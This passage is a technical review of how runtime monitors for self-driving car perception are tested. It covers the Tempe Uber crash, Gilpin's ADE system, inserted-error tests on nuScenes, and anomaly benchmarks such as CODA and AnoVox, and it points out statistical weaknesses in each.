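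$$\forall s,x,v:\ \big[\text{moving}(x,v,s)\wedge\text{near}(x,\text{self},s)\wedge\text{large}(x,s)\big]\Leftrightarrow\text{threat}(x,s)$$

The car's velocity is a description such as "fast", not a number, so gentle slowing does not break the first rule. The synthesizer checks every object and records it as a threat if it is moving, near and large. That record counts as a strong reason to trust the subsystem that reported the object.

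Under these rules a threat has to be moving, so a stopped car or an overturned truck is never one, and neither is the woman at the roadworks while she stands beside the lane. A lorry overtaking in the next lane is a threat whenever it counts as near, although drivers meet one every few minutes. The top priority protects only the people in the car, so under it a pedestrian counts only as a danger to the passenger. Gilpin set the priorities by hand and leaves learning them from experience and human feedback to future work.

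### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Gilpin's account follows the preliminary report on the crash. The final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, differs on several points:

| | Preliminary report, as Gilpin quotes it | Final report |
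|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Speed at that time | 43 mph | 44.3 mph |
| Software recognises an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Alert to the operator | The system was not designed to give one | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Source of the labels | Not stated | Radar for the first, LiDAR for all the others |

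The last difference matters most for Gilpin's test. Radar detected Herzberg first and classified her as a vehicle. LiDAR then classified her as an unknown object, alternated several times between vehicle and unknown, and changed to bicycle, back to unknown, and finally to bicycle again. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

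Uber's software used an object's label and past positions to predict its path, but discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. It therefore usually treated a newly relabelled object as stationary, and so not in the car's path. When the pedestrian kept one label long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

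The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but no alert sounded when the delay began, and she had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

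The sensors worked throughout the trip and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have raised an alarm. A consistency check on the labels would have found many inconsistencies. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the label had already changed twice. Under Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres, so braking had to start roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. An alarm at the second label change would have come about two seconds before an automatic brake had to act. Whether such an alarm would be tolerable depends on how often labels change in ordinary traffic, which Uber could have studied because its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

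Gilpin calls failed communication among subsystems the root cause of the crash. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021), the conference paper that followed the thesis, claims more generally that machines have accidents because they cannot reconcile conflicts between their parts. The NTSB's final report supports this only in part. The loss of Herzberg's history each time her label changed was arguably a failure of communication between perception and path prediction, but the report does not describe a conflict in which the car ignored one of its sensors. The NTSB instead named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, The Nation Thailand reported.

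A much simpler monitor might also have been enough. The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off while it was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In the simulations, the brake prevented the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results assume ideal sensors and come from the manufacturer, but they still weaken the case that this crash shows a need for explanations between subsystems.

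### The reconstruction in CARLA

Gilpin and her colleagues rebuilt the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded camera images and LiDAR data. They then ran ADE on the log. The three monitors returned these verdicts:

| Subsystem | Verdict | Main reason | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Unreasonable | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object have nothing in common except that they can be in the same place | Discount the labels |
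| LiDAR | Reasonable | The object is large and moving | Avoid the object |
| Tactics | Reasonable | The car has been moving fast and straight for the last ten seconds | Proceed |

LiDAR and tactics both passed their own checks but recommended incompatible actions. The synthesizer used the passenger-safety rule to resolve the conflict. The object LiDAR detected was moving, near and large, which violated the condition that no threat be present, so the synthesizer added the triple (object 4, is a, threat). Its final explanation recommended that the car "veer and slow down" because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. It also described the vision system as inconsistent and LiDAR as having "a reasonable and strong claim to avoid the object".

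Gilpin set two of the inputs by hand. She wrote the vision output herself instead of running a vision network on the simulated images, and made it switch between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object because the preliminary report mentioned those labels. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the LiDAR data to make the detected object the right length. Programs processed the rest of the LiDAR data.

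Both choices affect the result. The inserted labels were inconsistent, which is the error the vision monitor checks for. Size is one of the three conditions for a threat, so lengthening the object may have contributed to ADE's decision to favor LiDAR. Gilpin also checked that ADE's explanation resembled the official account of the crash, but the labels came from that same account. A match shows that ADE's rules can reach a sensible conclusion from those labels, but it is weak evidence that ADE would have reached the same conclusion from the car's own data.

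In the reconstruction, the vision labels change while the LiDAR output stays steady, so the synthesizer can reject the vision output and rely on LiDAR. According to the final report, however, the changing labels in the real car came from LiDAR. ADE might still have handled this, because its LiDAR monitor checks size and movement instead of labels, and Uber's software did keep tracking Herzberg until the crash. Finding out would require running ADE on the original sensor data.

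The test also does not measure lead time. Gilpin analysed her logs after the simulation had ended, but an explanation is useful to a car only if it comes at the right moment. When LiDAR first detected Herzberg, the car was about 100 metres away and could have stopped comfortably, so the explanation that it was going too fast to stop became true only later. The test can show that an alarm was correct, but it cannot measure false alarms because Gilpin did not compare the crash with similar scenes in which nothing was wrong, such as a cyclist riding safely in the next lane.

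### Altered objects in nuScenes

In the other test, which produced numerical results, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore in which people have given each object a label and a three-dimensional box. She added her own errors to this curated data because collecting real failures on purpose would mean driving into danger, which she calls unethical in *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*.

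She used the "mini" version of nuScenes, which has 18,538 annotations. An annotation is one object in one frame, so a car that stays in view is annotated many times. In each frame, a program picked half the objects at random and either replaced each object's label with another, keeping the overall mix of labels the same, or added noise to its size.

Gilpin drew the size errors from a range between zero and two standard deviations of the object's size, so that a monitor could plausibly confuse them with ordinary variation. An error that made a car 20 metres wide would be too easy to catch. She repeated the test ten times with new random errors and averaged the results.

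In her published example, the monitor found an adult pedestrian to be about the right size. When the program relabelled the same person as a traffic cone, the monitor rejected the label because the object was too tall. It also rejected the label "pedestrian" for a car, because the car was too wide and too deep.

Gilpin compared three settings of ADE. In the first, ADE ran without the synthesizer and reported every error that any subsystem's monitor found. In the second, it always accepted the output of one arbitrarily chosen subsystem. In the third, it used the passenger-safety priority. The two right-hand columns below are not in her thesis but are calculated from her figures, assuming that exactly half the objects were wrong.

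| Setting | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Share of errors missed | Share of sound objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 9.6% |

Gilpin reported on a poster about the thesis that the synthesizer reduced both false positives and false negatives. This is true of the safety priority, but always preferring one subsystem reduced false negatives and slightly increased false positives.

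To reduce misses, the synthesizer must have added alarms of its own. The setting without a synthesizer already reports everything that the subsystem monitors find, so choosing among those reports could not catch more errors. Gilpin writes that the safety setting gives threatening objects a higher priority for being classed as errors, which would add alarms but would not by itself explain why false alarms also fell. Separate results for threatening and harmless objects, and for label and size errors, would help to show where the improvement came from.

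The test is inadequate because it scores only whether the monitor judges an object correctly. In one example, ADE correctly rejects the label "traffic cone", but its explanation ends with a decision to ignore objects detected to the right, where there was a person. The test counts this as a success, yet a car that acted on the explanation would ignore a pedestrian. Ignoring those objects also contradicts Gilpin's principle that an unreasonable output should be given less weight rather than discarded.

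A monitor can also give a wrong reason for a correct verdict. In the example of the car relabelled as a pedestrian, the monitor flagged the object's size, but it also gave as a reason that the object was too far away to be near a street. The object's position was unchanged, and the monitor had not flagged it when the label was correct. In separate work, Gilpin had people rate explanations from her reasonableness monitors, but the percentages here do not take the content of the explanations into account.

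### What the percentages would mean on the road

Each row of Gilpin's results adds up to 100%, so the false positives and false negatives are shares of all cases. Half the objects were wrong, so a false negative figure of 1.7% means that the monitor missed 3.4% of the errors, and a false positive figure of 4.8% means that it flagged 9.6% of the sound objects. In a single run, that comes to about 315 missed errors and 890 false alarms.

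Making half of all objects wrong is useful for a test, but no car could drive with that many errors. Suppose instead that one object in 1,000 is wrong, and that the monitor misses errors and flags sound objects at the same rates as before. Both are illustrative assumptions, not Gilpin's measurements. Out of a million objects, the monitor would then correctly flag 966 of the 1,000 errors and wrongly flag about 95,900 sound objects. Only about 1% of its alarms would be true, compared with 91% in the test.

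Assuming that the rates carry over may make ADE look worse than it is. Gilpin shows one unaltered frame with 69 objects, all of which the monitor accepted. If it flagged each unaltered object independently 9.6% of the time, it would accept all 69 only about once in 1,000 tries. Gilpin may have picked a good example, the false alarms may have been concentrated in certain scenes or kinds of object, or the altered objects in a frame may have caused ADE to flag their neighbours too. Running ADE on the original nuScenes annotations would measure the false alarm rate directly and take very little effort.

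The ten runs add less evidence than they seem to, because they put new errors into the same objects in the same scenes. Averaging them reduces the effect of random variation in the errors but cannot show how well the monitor works on other objects and scenes. The 18,538 annotations are also far from independent, since many are of the same parked car or pedestrian half a second later.

### Faults that nobody inserted

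Antonante and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using errors that a perception system's own networks produced. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, to a driving simulator and built ten difficult scenes, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, a cyclist at a junction and two turkeys in the road. The simulator's record of each scene supplied the ground truth.

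Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from camera, LiDAR and radar data, then merges them into a fourth list. The monitor compares the lists in pairs, testing whether they contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether matching obstacles have the same label. Three tests on each of the six pairs make 18 tests, which ran every 0.3 seconds.

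A failed test shows that two lists disagree, but not which one is wrong. Antonante and colleagues therefore separate fault detection, determining whether anything is wrong, from fault identification, determining what is wrong. The most accurate of the several identification methods they tried was a factor graph. This model learns how likely each fault is and how reliable each test is, then finds the combination of faults that best explains all 18 results.

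The factor graph identified faults with 93.3% accuracy. (The paper's text gives 96.72% as the overall figure, but its table shows that this is the accuracy for the four lists alone. Accuracy for the modules that produced the lists was 83.03%.) The 93.3% cannot be compared with Gilpin's 93.5%, because Gilpin counts objects, half of them wrong, while Antonante and colleagues count possible faults at each moment, most of which are absent.

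The factor graph had a precision of 85% and a recall of 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults. These figures are consistent with the 96.72% accuracy if about 7% of the possible faults in the lists were present at any moment. In that case, a monitor that never reported a fault would have been about 93% accurate.

A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed detected faults correctly 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the learned factor graph, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Most methods detected faults with precision above 90% and recall above 80%. Deciding when a car should slow down may therefore not require identifying the faulty component, although repairing the system does.

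These percentages also have weaknesses. The main test set contains only 165 snapshots, taken from the same ten scenes as the training data. If nearly identical snapshots of the same moment ended up in both sets, the learned methods would look better than they are.

Another test used a scene that was not in the monitor's training data, in which a deer crossed the road. Over ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision. The car was moving slowly, at 6.16 metres per second, and needed about one second to stop, so the lead time was around six and a half seconds. This lead time is a calculation, because the alarm did not operate the brakes. There were no false alarms, but ten runs are too few to rule out a false alarm in up to a quarter of such runs.

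In one run, the monitor's alarm stopped while the car was still heading for a deer. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so a test failed and the monitor raised the alarm. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR missed it too. Because the camera and LiDAR both showed an empty road, every test passed and the alarm stopped. It resumed only when the radar detected the deer again.

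### Where inserted errors mislead

Gilpin's nuScenes test could not have revealed that gap. She changed an object's label or size but never removed an object or added a nonexistent one. Antonante and colleagues count both missing and nonexistent objects as faults. A monitor that checks whether each reported object is plausible has nothing to check when perception misses an object, so her test may have left out the most dangerous kind of perception error.

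Inserted errors also tend to leave other information about the object correct, which helps a monitor detect them. When a program changes "pedestrian" to "traffic cone", the box around the person keeps its full height, so the monitor can detect that the object is too tall for a cone. A real network is more likely to make this mistake when it has a poor view, for example if a barrier hides the woman at the roadworks from the waist down. The barrier could also make the measured object about as tall as a cone, so the label and the size would agree even though both were wrong. The 3.4% miss rate is therefore probably optimistic for a monitor that relies on disagreement. The deer is an example of the same problem in a system whose errors were not inserted.

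The experimenter also chooses how large the errors are. Gilpin writes that with noise much greater than two standard deviations, both false positives and false negatives would approach zero. This is plausible for false negatives, since larger errors are easier to catch. But making the wrong objects more wrong does not change the correct ones, so false positives should fall only if the monitor's threshold also becomes more lenient. Noise close to zero hardly changes an object. If the program drew every value in the range equally often, one in ten of the errors in an object's size changed it by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the test still counted these errors as misses if the monitor did not flag them.

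A single score also hides differences between kinds of error. If half the inserted errors were size errors and every miss was among them, the monitor would have missed 6.8% of size errors and no label errors. In a car whose perception errors are mostly size errors, it would then miss up to twice as many errors as the overall rate suggests. Reporting recall separately for each kind and size of error would let readers apply the results to a different mix.

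Testers also choose how long an inserted error lasts. Gilpin altered single frames because errors that last through a scene require careful tracking of each object. The Tempe crash unfolded over several seconds, and the sequence of labels mattered more than any single label. A monitor that compares successive frames would probably catch a one-frame error easily but miss a steady one, so a test with only one-frame errors could make it look better than it is.

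Inserting errors by hand is still useful for checking whether a monitor's rules work as intended, and for comparing two versions of a monitor on exactly the same errors. Gilpin's comparison of three settings is this kind of test, and the improvement from 85.6% to 93.5% is better evidence about the synthesizer than either number is about safety on the road. Inserted errors can also expose a weak monitor without a road test, for example if it accepts a traffic cone as tall as an adult.

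Tests with errors inserted by hand support a claim about real driving only to the extent that those errors resemble the ones a real perception system makes. An experimenter could make the errors more realistic by first measuring which labels a particular network confuses, at what distances, in what light and for how many frames, and then inserting errors in those proportions. Gilpin wanted to test ADE on the actual mistakes of leading nuScenes models, but most of their code was not public, and she found no trained model for the nuScenes challenges that she could use.

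## What recorded driving data and anomaly benchmarks can show

A perception network already makes errors on recorded driving, so a tester with reliable labels doesn't have to insert artificial ones. The tester runs the network over the recording, counts every difference from the labels as an error, and checks how many of those errors the monitor flags. Gilpin wanted to run this test in 2020, and later work has removed some of the obstacles.

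### The data problem in 2020

Gilpin objected to the driving in curated public data as well as the labels, because the drivers of the recording cars made no egregious mistakes. The nuScenes leaderboards, where research groups compete to detect and track objects, did not help her because most of the leading code was closed and the organisers keep the test data private. Most of the available algorithms had been trained on KITTI, an older dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, and needed significant changes to work on nuScenes. Existing anomaly datasets were also unsuitable because each contained the output of a single subsystem, whereas ADE checks for conflicts between several.

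Testing a monitor on a network's own errors requires clean labels, because evaluators can identify those errors only by comparing the network's output with correct labels. Clean labels are a problem when evaluators give them to the monitor in place of a network's output, as Gilpin did with the altered nuScenes data.

The complaint that recorded driving is too smooth is harder to answer. If the recorded driver never brakes too late or swerves, a monitor of the car's behaviour has nothing to detect, and running a new perception network on the recording doesn't change how the car drove.

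### How good the labels are

Public labels also contain more mistakes than Gilpin assumed. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, a program that looks for objects human annotators missed. Fixy learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are common for each kind of object. It then takes a network's detections in LiDAR data, links those that overlap from one frame to the next into tracks, and picks out the tracks that match no human label. An unmatched track with a plausible size and speed is probably a real object.

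Fixy ranks the tracks by their average log-likelihood. With $n$ measured features, each with a likelihood score $p_i$, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

In an example from Kang and colleagues, the network detects a truck in two frames. The truck's volume scores 0.37 in one frame and 0.39 in the other, and its speed scores 0.21, so the track's score is −1.17. An auditor checks whether each track is a real object, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

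Fixy's developers applied it to Lyft Level 5, a public driving dataset labelled by a commercial vendor. Searching by hand, they found label errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes. Some of the missing vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the car. About 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for a simpler rule that checks consistency between frames. An exhaustive audit of one 15-second scene from the developers' own organisation found 24 unlabelled objects, 18 of which Fixy had found. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second between other vehicles, that an earlier internal audit had missed.

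Kang and colleagues' results show that a professional vendor's labels can't be assumed to be correct. They did not examine nuScenes or KITTI, so their results don't show that Gilpin was wrong about those two datasets.

Missing labels can make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a network makes 100 real errors and the monitor flags 90 of them. The network also correctly detects 20 trucks that the annotators overlooked. The monitor correctly raises no alarm for these detections, but scoring against the labels counts them as 20 missed errors. Its measured recall is therefore 90 out of 120, or 75%, although its true recall is 90%.

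Label errors can also hide failures. If the annotators and the network both overlook a motorcycle, the test records no error. It then scores a monitor's silence as correct and an alarm based on the LiDAR data as false. As networks improve, label errors will make up a larger share of the apparent errors, so testers should audit at least a sample of the disagreements between the network and the labels before reporting a miss rate.

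### Collections of unusual scenes

Several research groups have built datasets of things that driving networks rarely see. Most networks that label images choose from a fixed list of classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, by Chan, Lis and colleagues, argues that this leaves them poorly prepared for an unfamiliar object on the road. It attributes slow progress largely to a lack of solid benchmarks and introduces one for finding such objects in images. Fishyscapes, an earlier benchmark for the same task, pastes foreign objects into ordinary street images and also includes photographs of real obstacles.

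Both benchmarks label the pixels that belong to the unusual object. The method under test gives every pixel an anomaly score, and researchers often summarise these scores with the area under the precision-recall curve. Scoring by pixel gives large objects more weight. If an image contains a sofa covering 20,000 pixels and a brick covering 200, a method that finds only the sofa has a recall of 99% by pixels and 50% by objects.

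High scores on the older benchmarks no longer distinguish methods well. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Bogdoll (2025) describes existing benchmarks as saturated and notes that most methods use only a camera.

CODA contains 1,500 real driving scenes from KITTI, nuScenes and a larger dataset called ONCE, with boxes around 5,937 unusual objects in the camera images. An object qualifies if it blocks or is about to block the car's path, or if it belongs to none of the usual classes. CODA relies on a review of existing labels in KITTI and nuScenes but uses an automated anomaly detector to search ONCE, so the ONCE portion may lack the kinds of object that the detector overlooks. Only 197 of the labelled objects are classed as obstructions, while 80% are traffic facilities, so an overall score on CODA mainly measures performance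 on roadside equipment.

Bogdoll extended CODA to LiDAR. For each box in a camera image, a program selected the LiDAR points in the wedge of space behind the box and grouped them into clusters. People then checked the result. The nuScenes LiDAR is sparse, so many small or distant objects had few or no points on them. A monitor that compares camera and LiDAR data would have little or no LiDAR data for those objects, even if they looked unusual in the image.

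AnoVox, a benchmark by Bogdoll and his colleagues, was designed for both cameras and LiDAR. It uses scenes from the CARLA simulator and divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, so that camera and LiDAR methods can be scored on the same cubes. It also includes a defined set of normal driving for training, which makes it clearer what counts as an anomaly. Bogdoll reports that current methods perform worse on AnoVox than on established benchmarks.

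AnoVox partly addresses Gilpin's complaint that no anomaly data covered several sensors. But its anomalies are in the car's surroundings, and Gilpin needed cases in which one subsystem was wrong and another was right. To get those from AnoVox, a tester would have to run separate camera and LiDAR networks on the scenes and look for errors that only one of them makes.

Dashcam videos add hazards that develop over time. *COOOL* (2024) presents 200 such videos, meant only for evaluation. Their hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. Students labelled the objects in every frame, and the labels also record the driver's reactions and the car's manoeuvres, according to *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a follow-up workshop. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a competition based on the videos, in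 which one task was to name the hazard. A monitor that must name the hazard gets less credit for a lucky alarm. But the videos come from a single camera in a car with a human driver, so they contain no errors by driving software.

Gilpin later worked on the data problem with Xu and Mi. In *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness* (Xu, Mi and Gilpin, 2022), they repeated the complaint that public driving datasets are "designed to be faultless" and introduced DANGER, a program that moves vehicles in an existing scene and renders new images. They used virtual KITTI, a computer-generated version of KITTI scenes, to create a car leaving a parking lot, a lane change and three cases of a vehicle cutting in.

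DANGER produces images of dangerous traffic, but the driving software may not fail on them. A good detector may label every vehicle in a cut-in correctly, and a perception monitor should then raise no alarm. The tester still has to run a network on the new images to find its errors.

*SafeAug* (Mo, Li and Di, 2025) edits real recordings instead, to make the images more authentic. The method detects vehicles in the camera image, estimates their distance and transforms the scene so that they appear closer. It can move only the vehicles that its own detector finds, so it is unlikely to produce dangerous scenes involving the vehicles that are hardest to detect. An edited image would also contradict the original LiDAR record, so a consistency monitor might raise an alarm because of the editing.

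### Unusual input and wrong output

Most of these collections label what is unusual, which may differ from what a network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, examined how much this matters. Let $f(x)$ be the network's answer for input $x$, $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ the set of inputs that resemble the training data. A perfect failure monitor and a perfect novelty monitor, where 1 means an alarm, are then

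$$m_f^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(x)=\Omega(x)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad m^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The definition of the novelty monitor does not include the network $f$, so the perfect novelty monitor raises the same alarms even if engineers replace $f$ with a network that makes different mistakes.

Someone also has to choose where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% at normal brightness to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two and 37.9% at a factor of four. If images at a factor of two count as out of distribution, a perfect novelty monitor will reject all of them, although the network classifies four out of five correctly.

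Guérin and colleagues then tested how well unfamiliar input predicts a network's errors. They combined each of three public sets of small images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input: three sets of images from new classes, three alterations (brightness, blur and coarse pixels) and three attacks that change an image slightly to fool a network. With two network designs, this made 54 combinations. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty monitor and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

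For images from new classes, the perfect novelty monitor's median recall was below 93%, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in most of those tests. Recall was even lower for altered and attacked images. Precision was also lower for these images, because the network often gave the right answer on images that the monitor rejected. For new classes, precision was always 100%, because a network cannot correctly identify a class missing from its list.

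The 93% probably overstates how well novelty detection catches errors, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of ordinary images wrong and every image from a new class wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 630 errors on ordinary images and 10,000 on new ones, so a perfect novelty monitor catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images are from new classes, the network makes about 624 errors on ordinary images and 100 on new ones, and the same monitor catches only 14%. Most input on the road is ordinary, so a novelty monitor that scores perfectly on an anomaly benchmark could still miss most of the errors there.

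Novelty scores are also a poor guide to choosing a monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations, and the results for detecting unfamiliar images differed from those for detecting errors. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that rejects images whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images.

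They also found that leaving misclassified images out of the monitor's training data raised Outside-the-Box's average recall from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network misclassified, which for one network were 127 of 50,000. Leaving these images out makes sense only if the aim is to detect errors.

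None of these images came from driving, so the percentages don't carry over to cars. The logical point still applies, and researchers have continued to build on it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

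Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue for defining corner cases based on the training data. They say that engineers can't list every difficult situation, and that such lists ignore what the network has already learned to handle. Their method detects unusual cases without a manual specification, including combinations such as a small obstacle in fog. To test such combinations, they added fog to an existing road obstacle dataset.

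This is a good reason to use novelty when choosing which scenes to collect and label next, but it doesn't justify using a novelty score as evidence that a monitor catches failures. Once a dataset has correct labels, measuring errors directly takes little more than running the network. Guérin and colleagues suggest including unfamiliar images in such tests, which would keep the useful part of the anomaly benchmarks. For CODA, a tester could run a particular detector on all 1,500 scenes and count a monitor's alarm as correct only if the detector had made a mistake.

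### Errors that models make by themselves

After finding missing labels, Kang and colleagues used Fixy to look for a trained LiDAR network's own errors in five Lyft scenes. They first removed the errors that simple rules could find, such as objects that flickered in and out of view. Of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they chose detections the network was unsure about. The network had been up to 95% confident in some of the errors Fixy found, so an uncertainty monitor would probably have missed them.

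Fixy ranks errors in a finished recording, so the 82% measures the precision of a short list, not how a monitor would perform in a moving car. It also doesn't measure how many errors the list missed.

Bogdoll looked for failures without using correct labels. He had two systems classify each LiDAR point as moving or static, and treated disagreement as a sign that one of them was wrong. The system under test had learned from human labels and combined a network that recognises kinds of object with another that recognises movement.

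The comparison system worked out movement from unlabelled recordings. It removed the ground points, predicted how far each remaining point would move by the next frame, and subtracted the car's own motion. It then grouped nearby points and kept the groups whose points moved consistently. Finally, it regrouped those points by how they moved and classed a group as moving if its median speed was above 1.1 metres per second, roughly walking pace. It covered only points within 25 metres that were visible to the front camera.

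Bogdoll ran both systems on 20,350 frames of ordinary driving from KITTI and inspected the results by hand, using earlier and later frames to judge what had moved.

| Verdict on a LiDAR point | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Both systems say static | 94.4% |
| Both say moving | 0.9% |
| Only the comparison system says moving | 2.2% |
| Only the system under test says moving | 2.4% |

The two systems disagreed on about 5% of the points, a low figure partly because most points belong to things that plainly don't move. Of the points that at least one system labeled as moving, both labeled only about one in six that way.

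The disagreements exposed real failures in ordinary traffic. The system under test labelled a moving cyclist and two walking pedestrians as static, and a parked car as moving. It had particular trouble at red lights and when a car was parked directly ahead. The comparison system often falsely detected movement when the car turned or drove over a speed bump. In rare cases both systems made the same mistake, such as labelling two walking pedestrians as static.

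Bogdoll writes that the failures his method revealed occurred most often in seemingly normal situations. This is partly because he searched mainly normal situations. The systems disagreed on 26% to 30% of the points in the CODA scenes, compared with 5% in ordinary scenes. Different sensors and surroundings may explain some of the increase, but the share was 27% even in CODA's KITTI scenes, which are close to the training data. Unusual scenes therefore seem to cause more disagreement per point, though they are far less common. If one scene in 1,000 were unusual and the rates stayed at 27% and 5%, ordinary scenes would still account for more than 99% of the disagreements.

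Disagreement was also a poor way to find the unusual objects themselves. When Bogdoll treated every disputed point in CODA as a detected anomaly, precision was 13% and recall was 26%. Points that the method had filtered out counted as misses, which lowered the recall. Some disputed points outside the labelled objects may have been real errors on ordinary objects, so the low precision is weak evidence of how well the method finds failures.

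Bogdoll's method has no known miss rate, because nobody labelled all the failures in the 20,350 frames. If the failures it found were used to test other monitors, the test set would contain almost no cases in which both systems made the same mistake, so a monitor that relies on disagreement would look better than it is. The method is more useful for narrowing a manual search, since people need to examine only about 5% of the data. Checking a random sample of the other 95% would give some idea of what it misses.

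In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) had labels, so they could count misses. They ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available object detector, on images from the driving dataset BDD100K and trained a monitor to predict when the detector would miss an object. The monitor uses the weather, the kind of road, the time of day and measures of brightness, contrast and sharpness, but doesn't examine the objects in the image.

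The monitor learned ten groups of similar conditions, and a rule for each, from 6,127 training images. It uses fuzzy logic, so an image can partly belong to a group. The monitor predicts unreliable detection for two of the groups, very dark images of city streets on clear nights and images of city streets on overcast days. Each group has a typical image, so an engineer can see what kinds of scene lead to that prediction.

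Salvi and colleagues excluded the conditions of those two groups from the detector's permitted operating conditions. They then tested the monitor on the remaining images, about 87% of 2,626 new ones. They compared the monitor with three standard classifiers trained on the same information and reported safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

The published scores appear to be calculated from all 2,626 images for some monitors and from about 2,290 for others, so they aren't directly comparable. When converted back into counts, the scores for all four monitors give the same total of 1,088 images in which the detector missed at least one object. In 13 images it missed a car directly ahead, which Salvi and colleagues counted as hazardous. The table shows the rates calculated from these counts. The last two columns come from a separate test on hazardous misses.

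| Monitor | Images with a missed object flagged | Images without one flagged | Hazardous misses flagged, out of 13 | Other images flagged in the hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% | 5 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 45% | 3 | 46% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% | 11 | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 4% | 3% | 0 | 4% |

All four monitors flagged images with a missed object at nearly the same rate as images without one, so none did much better than guessing. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses because it flagged three-quarters of all images. The fuzzy monitor raised few alarms of any kind, and therefore few false ones. Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability, but their tables show that it had the lowest safety gain in both tests.

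They suggest the gain was low because the detector was already working in conditions where it was reliable, leaving little for a monitor to improve. This is unconvincing for missed objects in general, since the detector had missed something in almost half of those images. The monitor may deserve some credit for the 13% of images already excluded, where it would have been most likely to raise an alarm. A fairer test would have counted those as alarms too.

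Thirteen hazardous misses are too few to show much about how well a monitor catches them. A monitor with a true recall of 21% would still have about a 5% chance of catching none. The more useful finding may be that only about one in 84 images with a missed object contained a hazardous miss, as Salvi and colleagues defined it. A monitor could therefore do well on errors in general and still be almost untested on the ones that cause crashes.

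### What a replay leaves out

Still images can't show how long an error lasts. Salvi and colleagues assume that the car's tracking software remembers a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and that five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the detector would have to miss the car for 1.4 seconds to cause a crash. Their test uses single images, so it counts every missed car directly ahead as hazardous, even if the miss would last only one frame. With video, a tester could ignore brief errors that the tracker corrects.

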